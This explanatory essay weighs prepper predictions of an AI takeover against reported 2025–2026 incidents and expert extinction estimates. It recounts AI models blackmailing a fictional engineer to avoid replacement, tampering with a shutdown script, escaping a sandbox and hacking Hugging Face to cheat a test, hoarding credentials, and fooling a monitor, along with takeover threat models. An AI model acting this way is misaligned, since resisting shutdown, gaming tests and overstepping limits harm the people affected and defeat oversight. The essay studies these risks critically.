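Some of the hosts' warnings describe real events, such as sudden market crashes caused by trading programs and thefts by criminals using cloned voices, but neither involves an AI seeking power. The hosts also say that AI already runs grids, markets and traffic. This doesn't distinguish AI from ordinary automation, such as a program that balances the load on a power line, which can fail badly but can't decide to do something else.

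Mike Adams gives the simplest version of the prediction in a July 2026 healthranger article. He argues that an AI wouldn't need nuclear weapons, because it could turn off the power grid, halt the fuel refineries, stop food deliveries and wait. It would do this by hacking or by deceiving officials with faked messages. He thinks most city dwellers would die within weeks, while people with wells, gardens and solar panels would survive.

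Rawles's prediction requires an AI that tries to escape, succeeds, copies itself and keeps running, coerces people, controls or disables physical systems, and can't be stopped. The podcast's version doesn't require an escape, since people install the AI themselves. Adams's version requires little coercion, because people are killed rather than made to obey. All three require the AI to reach physical systems and overcome whatever people do in response.

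### Trying to escape

Rawles's evidence that an AI would want to escape comes largely from staged tests. In the best known, from 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails hinted that a newer model would soon replace it. In 84 percent of runs, the model threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible for the replacement, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. In another test, the model made backups after concluding that it had already escaped to an outside machine.

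Rawles also cites a June 2025 report that an AI had changed its own code to prevent a shutdown. He probably means an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes tampered with a script that was about to switch it off. The script was part of the test computer, so the model didn't change its own code.

Anthropic later concluded that the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Rawles's posts portray AI similarly. The company says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail, but The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic still considers the wider problem unsolved. In simulations from summer 2026, Anthropic studied other failures, such as agents that altered records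 or hid a change to a program.

The tests show that a model can act to preserve itself when a scenario pushes it that way, but not that it would do so unprompted, and they don't measure self-awareness. The real incidents of 2026 are better evidence, and they point to a different motive.

### Getting out

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a real sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to work in. They reached the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The most active was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

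The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May an agent had found a way to reach the internet, and other agents learned of it from the board. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't understand what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents soon had another.

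Between 10 and 13 July the agents used passwords they had found and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and announced this on 21 July.

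The agents were trying to cheat on a test. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the break-in. Most of the agents had already worked out the answer they needed, but believed the grading program also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

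Some agents went beyond cheating. They stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". This is the closest real event so far to the resource gathering that AI theorists predict. Other agents looked at the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

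Day 1 of Rawles's scenario has therefore happened in a limited sense, with no sign that it required self-awareness. The agents reached systems outside OpenAI's computers, but OpenAI reports no copy of a model leaving them. According to an update to the company's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), it deactivated and encrypted the research model.

Anthropic identified four incidents in which its own models had also reached beyond their test environment, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, so they mostly didn't have to break out. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept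 stating in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic reran the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic called this behavior reckless and concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has also hired METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to investigate independently.

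The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting real forms, reaching data behind a fee or access token, and getting around limits on a web tool. Some involved American government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of the cases as persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

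In the strangest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip. It was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it came to a police page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found out on 28 September, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable". Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that Trump administration officials had announced that AI companies must now notify the people affected by such incidents.

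These events make the self-awareness in Rawles's prediction look unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on a more ordinary cause. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems to succeed at a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models did anything as bad. A system that has learned to get the score by any means may break out of a sandbox whether or not it is self-aware.

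### Spreading and staying hidden

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports in these cases that a model copied itself to outside computers and kept running there, which Day 2 requires. Researchers call this a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, METR judged that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it very hard to remove.

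That judgment came before the summer's incidents, and the agents have improved since. Amodei wrote in September that a more capable group of misaligned agents might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he had in mind a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is much closer to Rawles's Day 2 than most outsiders would expect from the head of an AI company. But the forecast is about a system that doesn't exist yet, and Amodei offered it as a reason to slow down.

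A hijacked computer can relay messages or attack others without being able to run the AI. The most capable models need banks of expensive, specialized chips, so a thermostat or doorbell camera could be used to spy or relay messages but not to run the model. An escaped model would have to rent or steal time in large data centers, whose owners monitor their electricity use and bills. Rawles expects the AI to spread its functions over many networks to avoid deletion. This is possible in principle, but a model split across ordinary computers would run very slowly because its parts would have to exchange huge amounts of data over the internet. Smaller, more efficient models would weaken this objection, and such models keep appearing.

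On Day 4, the AI defeats its rivals. Something similar happened in a test where Anthropic had several Claude agents compete for resources in one workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a competitor, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In the real incident at OpenAI in July, the agents divided up the work and shared discoveries, but they also got in one another's way, and one complained on the board that another group had ignored its requests to pause. Rawles assumes a single AI with a single plan, but nothing in that incident fit this assumption.

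### Making people obey

In the twelve-day scenario, the AI relies more on coercion than on hacking. It bribes or threatens leaders on Day 5, editors on Day 6 and whole chains of command on Day 8, and it punishes resisters on Day 10. In another SurvivalBlog post, Rawles predicts that AIs will hire "henchmen" to act for them in the physical world, including to commit murder, and that cults of AI followers will supply volunteers.

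He also uses coercion to explain the escape. His summer post on SurvivalBlog considers a rule that developers test new agents only on computers with no connection to outside networks. He predicts that at least one AI would bribe, trick or seduce a developer into plugging in a cable. That could happen, but the 2026 incidents did not require an AI to manipulate a developer. OpenAI's agents found a technical way out and Anthropic's were connected by mistake, and a computer with no outside connection would have stopped both.

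There is little evidence of coercion itself. The blackmailed engineer was fictional, and neither company's account of the 2026 incidents includes a threat against a real person. One of the July agents did propose sending a dataset's owner a polite email to ask for access, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. Another agent told it not to, saying that this would be a form of manipulation.

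Agents did pressure one another. One had paused over an attack on Hugging Face, reasoning that its instructions didn't cover real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and carried on. People can also be rushed into bad decisions. But Rawles's prediction requires officials in rival countries to give in at about the same time, with very few of them going to the police, the press or their own intelligence service. Blackmail works best on an isolated victim, and a worldwide campaign would produce thousands of victims with a common enemy.

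### Cutting off power, fuel and food

The 2026 incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic describe involved servers, websites and databases, not power stations, refineries or water plants. Agents skilled enough to break into a software company might well be able to break into a utility, and people could direct them to try, but the idea of an AI doing so on its own remains an extrapolation.

Disabling a system is much easier than running one. Adams's scenario requires the AI only to disable systems, while Rawles's also requires it to run them, because on Day 11 it has to make the obedient countries richer.

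The trouble with Adams's version is that computers need electricity too. Data centers have backup generators, but these usually hold only days' worth of fuel, and refineries and tanker drivers have to supply more. The chips also wear out, and the factories that replace them rely on thousands of specialized suppliers. An AI that cut off power, fuel and food would soon lose its own power and supplies. It could try to keep its own data centers supplied, but it would still need people to operate the power plants and repair the lines, and those people would need food. An AI capable of planning a mass killing would presumably recognize this and wait until robots could do the work.

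Rawles recognizes that the AI would depend on electricity, since his remedy is to cut its power. The two men both write for people who want to survive a takeover, but they disagree about whether the AI would use a blackout as a weapon or be destroyed by one.

### Whether people could stop it

Rawles believes that once an AI starts to spread, "it won't be able to be stopped". People did stop the agents in July 2026, when Hugging Face's security staff detected and contained the intrusion with help from their own AI tools, and OpenAI shut down the test. But the agents had been reaching the internet on and off for weeks. They had also recovered within days of the rebuilding in early July, when nobody understood what they were doing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses, which wasn't running on that test, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

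Monitoring also has limits. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 episode, the monitor missed it because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor too.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their AI training, contrary to Rawles's claim that no manager dares to pause. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks, and earlier in the year had moved about 150 engineers to security and related work. Neither company is stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Rawles was right about the competitive pressure, which both companies cite when they call for an industry-wide agreement.

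Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the company's own rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The best outside judgments come from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of safeguards or good training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

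If people are safe because AI models have limited abilities, that reassurance weakens as the models improve. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed again that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Systems that help build their successors could leave less time to improve the safeguards.

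The International AI Safety Report, which governments commission from a large panel of experts, gave its reassuring assessment of current systems in February 2026, before these incidents. According to Axios, before an AI could take over, it would need to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. By August, agents had got into real-world systems and kept a project going for days, but they had shown little ability to hide their actions. Claude made no attempt to conceal what it did, and OpenAI's agents discussed their actions on a board that investigators could later read.

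### The book that Rawles recommends

Rawles refers his readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They share his alarm, but their argument is different and in some ways stronger.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can yet read the model's aims from those numbers. The process rewards good behavior in training, but many different drives could produce that behavior. They compare it with evolution, which favored ancestors who had surviving children, yet produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They argue that a far more capable AI would also find ways to satisfy its drives that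 its makers never imagined.

The next step follows the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip example, but the AI has another reason to remove people because they might build a rival superintelligence. The AI would succeed because it would be better at planning than they are. Someone who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict the winner.

This argument doesn't require AI to be self-aware. A chess program defends its queen without feeling anything, and Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in that sense, for behavior that reliably steers toward an outcome. Their argument also fits the July incident better than Rawles's account, since agents that were only trying to pass a test ended up collecting passwords.

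The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes, steals money and gets people to work for it, much as in the first week of Rawles's scenario. Sable then stays hidden, releases an engineered disease and lets human society keep things running until machines can replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an illustration. They expect a real superintelligence to do something nobody had thought of, so they wouldn't defend a twelve-day timetable.

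Prepping would not help anyone survive the ending the book predicts. The AI's industry keeps growing until it uses up the earth's surface or makes it too hot for life, so Rawles's off-grid farm would be no safer than a city apartment. Anyone who accepts the argument has more reason to spend money on preventing the AI from being built than on a retreat.

The main dispute is over how far the comparison with evolution holds. Critics of the book, including the philosopher William MacAskill, reply that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, look inside it and retrain it. Anthropic's results give them some support. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people can correct systems they can still catch, but would get no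 second attempt with the first superintelligence. The evidence also supports them on one point, since Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly.

### Turning off the power to stop the AI

Rawles doesn't think anyone could delete an AI that had spread across the world's servers. He sees one "viable remedy", which he calls a "Grid-Drop Coup De Grace". People would disable the power grids and the internet, taking nearly all computers offline, and then slowly rebuild with machines that contain no AI and have no outside connection. He admits that the internet could never return in its present form and that the shutdown might cause a depression lasting five or six decades, but he prefers that to "generations of slavery".

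Rawles's cure would itself be a collapse by any strict definition. Power, money and communications would fail for a lifetime, and the food supply would fail with them. Even a short power failure can kill people. Millions of Texans lost power, some for several days, during a winter storm in February 2021, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm. Adams expects people who depend on the grid to die within weeks once power, fuel and food stop. If he is right, Rawles's cure would kill most of the people who would die in the AI takeover Adams predicts.

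The shutdown might not work. It would have to be worldwide, and any country that kept its power on would give the AI somewhere to run while gaining an enormous advantage over its neighbors. Rawles says that companies can't pause for a few weeks because they fear their competitors, and governments would have far more reason to hesitate over a 50-year shutdown. Many data centers could run for a while on their own generators, and solar panels and batteries, which Rawles recommends to his readers, would keep other computers going. Cutting the power also wouldn't erase copies of the AI stored on disks, which could run again once someone switched the machines back on. That is presumably why he wants to ban connections between sites even after the rebuilding.

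Someone would also have to decide when to cut the power. Rawles tells readers to distrust every reassuring report after a takeover, and the AI he describes can fake orders and recordings. If a government announced that it was cutting the power to save humanity, many of his readers would see an attack by the AI or by a tyrant. Cutting the power would do as much damage after a false alarm as after a real one.

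In his summer post, he raises the political objection himself. He doubts that most people would endure cold, darkness and economic collapse just to stop an AI, and predicts that "mobs" will demand the power back. They would have good reasons, since clean water, refrigerated insulin and working hospitals depend on it.

Smaller measures have a better record. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face ended the intrusion by stopping programs, canceling passwords and rebuilding servers, without cutting off the electricity. Those steps might fail against a much more capable system, but a system that could spread everywhere could probably also anticipate a plan that Rawles had published on the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares want to act much earlier, through an international agreement that would keep the specialized chips under supervision and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. People would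 then give up one technology in advance instead of nearly all of them afterwards.

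## How likely is extinction? Prepper claims and expert estimates

Preppers who warn of an AI takeover often put odds on human extinction. Mike Adams gives 99.9 percent. James Wesley Rawles gives "better than 50/50 odds" once an AI has turned against humanity. Some insiders at AI companies give lower but still alarming odds. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. These three figures don't measure the same thing, because Rawles's is conditional and Hubinger's covers only a decade.

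### What p(doom) measures

AI researchers call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom." Axios describes it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that people disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

The table shows how much the best-known figures differ. Most come from Axios or from *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), a Health Policy Watch news report.

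| Who | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.99% | Superintelligence kills everyone | 100 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Usually quoted without one |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "Annihilation" | Usually quoted without one |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament | 3% | AI causes human extinction | To 2100 |
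| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 0.4% | AI causes human extinction | To 2100 |

Hubinger's figure is closer to Yampolskiy's than it looks, because it covers a shorter period. If a 10 percent risk per decade stayed constant, it would add up to about 65 percent over a century. Hubinger may not expect the risk to stay constant, since he could think most of the danger falls in the few years when superintelligence first appears.

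The widest definition of doom in common use comes from Nick Bostrom. Singer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* quotes his 2002 essay, which counts any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, the last day of Rawles's twelve-day scenario is doom if the AI's rule is permanent, even if nobody dies. A blackout that killed most Americans would not be doom if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt. The collapse that most preppers have in mind is therefore not counted in p(doom).

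Even careful writers confuse extinction with existential catastrophe, a broader category that includes it. The philosopher Peter Singer reports that his colleague Toby Ord put the probability of human extinction in the next 100 years at about one in six, but Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe.

Some estimates are also conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Rawles recommends, makes a conditional claim in its title. A reader could accept that claim completely and still have a low p(doom) if she expects governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

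Hubinger's figure has no such condition, but he qualified it. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him saying Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He called the risk from existing models low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the number was his personal view and that Anthropic has not officially adopted it.

Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to putting a number on the risk in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates the risk at 10 to 20 percent, more or less agrees. He told CNN that people who give such probabilities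 are "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent

Adams took his 99.9 percent figure from Roman Yampolskiy, who teaches at the University of Louisville and has written several books on AI safety. In his July 2026 healthranger article, Adams calls the figure "a statistical certainty" and cites an interview that Yampolskiy gave to the program Decentralize TV in September 2025. *AI safety expert warns superintelligence could end humanity*, a summary of the interview that Adams published under his pen name, Health Ranger, applies the figure to the next century, but the July article leaves out that time frame. None of the Yampolskiy quotes in the summary includes a number.

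He discussed the odds at more length in a 2024 conversation recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Fridman asked how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilization. Yampolskiy asked, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman suggested a hundred years, and Yampolskiy replied with an analogy instead of a figure. The figure "99.99 and many more nines" came from Fridman's introduction.

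On Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked Yampolskiy whether 99.99 percent was right or missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," he answered. He said he keeps meeting people who fear AI for reasons independent of his own, and that each one logically adds another nine.

The extra nines in these predictions seem to be mainly for emphasis. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent cuts humanity's chance of survival from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. If these were measurements, that difference would matter a great deal, and Adams would have to explain why he used the more hopeful one.

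Companies are spending heavily to build AI as capable as people, and Yampolskiy expects superintelligence to follow quickly. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and he thinks nobody ever will. He compares a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right on the first try and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. In *Don't Build Gods*, a September 2026 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, he was still arguing that controllable superintelligence is a misguided goal.

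The perpetual motion analogy is too strong. The laws of physics rule out every such machine, whereas Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee control of AI. Things can go well without a guarantee. For example, many medieval cathedrals are still standing, although their masons had no way to calculate the loads on them.

For humans to go extinct, a failure of control would also have to kill everyone. Yampolskiy told Fridman that people had probably made every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. Fridman replied that it is a big leap from unintended behavior to the destruction of civilization. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with a system's abilities, so failures are small today only because the systems are weak. This is a good reason to worry about stronger systems, but it doesn't show that nearly every failure of a strong one would kill everyone.

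The best argument for a very high estimate is that even a small yearly risk compounds over time. A 5 percent risk of extinction every year would leave humanity with less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. But for the chance of extinction within a century to reach 99.99 percent, the risk would have to be nearly 9 percent every year, with no improvement in safety.

Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent also requires near certainty about every step in his argument. If he were 99 percent sure of each of three steps (that superintelligence will arrive, that nobody could control it and that it would then kill everyone), the combined probability would be about 97 percent. A total of 99.99 percent allows only a one in ten thousand chance that any step is wrong. Yet he told Digital Disruption that he could be wrong, that one of his proofs might contain a mistake, and that there was a tiny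 chance people would choose to build only specialized AI tools.

Adding a nine for each new worrier works only if their reasons are independent. Two unrelated dangers that each left a 10 percent chance of survival would together leave 1 percent. But many of the scenarios assume that someone will soon build a superintelligence that nobody can control, and if that assumption is false, all of those scenarios are wrong.

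Yampolskiy's number is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly he believes something, rather than a statistic. An actuary can give a man of 70 about a 2 percent chance of dying within a year because there are records of thousands of men who reached that age, but nobody has records of civilizations that built superintelligence. Personal probabilities can be useful, and researchers can check them in bulk. If a forecaster gives 70 percent to a hundred different events, about 70 of them should happen. Checking a claim of 99.99 percent would take many thousands of comparable forecasts, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

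Adams then applies Yampolskiy's figure, which is about a superintelligence that puts all of humanity at risk, to a different event. In the same article, he expects off-grid homesteaders to survive and imagines an AI deciding to eliminate 90 percent of humans, which would leave around 800 million people alive.

### Rawles's odds and their condition

In his summer post on SurvivalBlog, Rawles puts the odds of "human extinction, or near-extinction" at "better than 50/50", but only once the Singularity has arrived and an AI has decided to turn against humanity. Because this is a conditional probability, someone could accept it and still think extinction unlikely, since they may doubt that those conditions will be met.

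To get an overall probability, a reader has to multiply Rawles's odds by the chance that the earlier events happen. The table below shows the arithmetic with invented numbers for three imaginary readers. All three accept Rawles's claim, which is set at 60 percent.

| Invented reader | AI passes human control this century | It then turns against humanity | Extinction or near-extinction follows | Overall |
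|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 5% | 5% | 60% | 0.15% |
| Uncertain | 30% | 20% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Worried | 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% |

The three readers agree entirely with Rawles about what a hostile AI would do, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of 160, only because of their different numbers in the first two columns. Rawles gives no numbers for those columns, but he is probably closest to the worried reader, since he writes that AIs will "almost inevitably" gain control and that several experts have warned of a Singularity by 2029.

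A full estimate would also include routes that don't involve a hostile AI, such as a terrorist using an ordinary AI tool to design a virus. It would also need to define "near-extinction." If the term means a few thousand survivors, Rawles's retreats would make little difference to the total, but if it means a few hundred million, he is predicting something much milder than Yampolskiy.

### What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

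In the largest survey of personal estimates, conducted in 2023, researchers questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median respondent answered 5 percent. The averages were well above 10 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

Another group of respondents in the same survey answered a narrower question, about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. These answers are inconsistent, because the narrower event is one way for the broader event to happen and can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If a few words can double the answer, the 5 percent shows little more than that many AI researchers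 take the danger seriously.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts estimated the odds of various catastrophes by 2100. Superforecasters are volunteers who were consistently more accurate than their peers in research funded by US intelligence and associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-founded the institute. The superforecasters put the odds of AI-driven extinction at 0.4 percent, and the AI specialists put them at 3 percent. The organizers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

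They also asked about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI specialists put that at 12 percent and the superforecasters at about 2 percent. Those figures include extinction. Without it, they fall to about 9 percent and 1.6 percent, so both groups thought a catastrophe with survivors was at least three times as likely as extinction. Such a catastrophe is much closer to what preppers prepare for.

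The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Anderson found that a health report published in October 2026 still based its extinction odds on these figures. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade alone is more than three times what the specialists then gave for the whole century.

A smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field helps explain the disagreement. The 111 AI experts surveyed fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they can't. Most of the experts (78 percent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip example. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be less worried because they haven't come across the arguments,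 or they may have ignored the arguments because they already found them implausible.

### What it would take to kill everyone

Humans are hard to wipe out. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to miss the threat or fail to respond in time. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people.

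In 2025, RAND Corporation researchers examined what an AI would need to do to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate overheating of the climate. They didn't estimate a probability. They found that nuclear war was unlikely to be enough even if every warhead exploded, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. Disease and climate were harder to dismiss. The researchers couldn't describe a scenario in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but they couldn't rule one out either.

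They concluded that the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while it stayed undetected, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. Current AI is furthest from meeting the last requirement. The first is debatable, because an AI might destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal. Rawles's escaped AI meets the requirements for control and deception but never has to survive without people, because it keeps them as subjects.

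Yampolskiy would object to this method. He told Fridman that when people ask how a superintelligence would kill everyone, they are really asking how he would do it. Squirrels planning to kill humans, he said, would never consider the methods that humans can come up with. His point is a fair warning that RAND's list can't be complete. But no one can say how likely unknown methods are to exist, so they can't support a figure like 99.99 percent.

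### Why forecasters and AI specialists disagree

Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. People have predicted the end of the world many times and it has never come, so their starting estimate is tiny. AI specialists instead begin with the technology, see that nobody can fully explain what goes on inside the models, and ask what would stop a much more capable one from causing a catastrophe. Selection probably affects the estimates too, because people who fear AI are more likely to spend their careers studying its dangers than people who find the idea silly.

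The tournament gave both sides months to persuade each other, with little effect. The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all of them specialists, put an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. After weeks of discussion neither group had moved much. The two groups did agree on some evidence that ought to change their minds by 2030, above all whether an independent evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In early 2026 METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it hard to remove, which partly meets that condition.

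Neither group has a track record of predicting extinction, but the institute could check some of their shorter-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, which is some reason to listen to them about the speed of progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone, or could. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

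Superforecasters develop their skill on questions that are settled within months or a few years, which lets them learn from their mistakes. AI specialists know how models work but have no special knowledge of how epidemics end or how societies recover. A reasonable range for the probability of extinction by 2100 probably covers both groups' answers, from well under 1 percent to 10 percent or more.

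### Whether any risk is too much

Rawles has an argument that would make all these estimates unnecessary. When people tell him that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, he replies that if the risks include human subservience or extinction, they outweigh the benefits "even if the risk only measures .001%", or one chance in 100,000.

The argument assumes that AI carries at least that much risk, which few of the people quoted above would dispute. It also assumes that extinction is so bad that a 1 in 100,000 chance of it outweighs any possible benefit, and that giving up AI wouldn't create an equally grave danger.

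The claim about benefits is doubtful if only people now alive count. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82,000 expected deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so an AI that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save about 120,000 lives in a year.

Applied consistently, Rawles's rule would forbid much more than AI. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a 2026 study of nuclear risk, uses a mathematical model to estimate that keeping nuclear weapons on high alert poses a danger to civilization of roughly 0.1 to 1 percent per year. Extinction would be less likely. The estimate depends on debatable assumptions, and the study finds that the danger appears to have fallen substantially since the Cold War. But even if the yearly risk of extinction were only a hundredth of the lower figure, it would reach Rawles's limit every year. His rule would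 then require every nuclear power to disarm at once, even if it believed the weapons protected it.

Rawles's own remedy for an AI takeover, a worldwide shutdown of electricity lasting decades, fails the same test. It must have at least one chance in 100,000 of ending in extinction or subservience, through war, famine or the dictators who would thrive in the chaos. Rawles could reasonably answer that doing nothing would by then be more dangerous, but he would then be weighing one risk against another, which his rule is supposed to make unnecessary. Risks also need to be weighed before a takeover, because AI might help people survive other threats, such as an engineered plague.

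Singer's column contains the strongest defence of Rawles's position. Many philosophers think that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born afterwards. If humanity could last for millions of years, those people would vastly outnumber the living, and even a tiny chance of losing them all might outweigh very large benefits. Extinction also allows no second attempt, and with AI a few companies are imposing the risk on everybody else. But anyone who gives future generations this much weight must also count them when AI might reduce some other risk of extinction.

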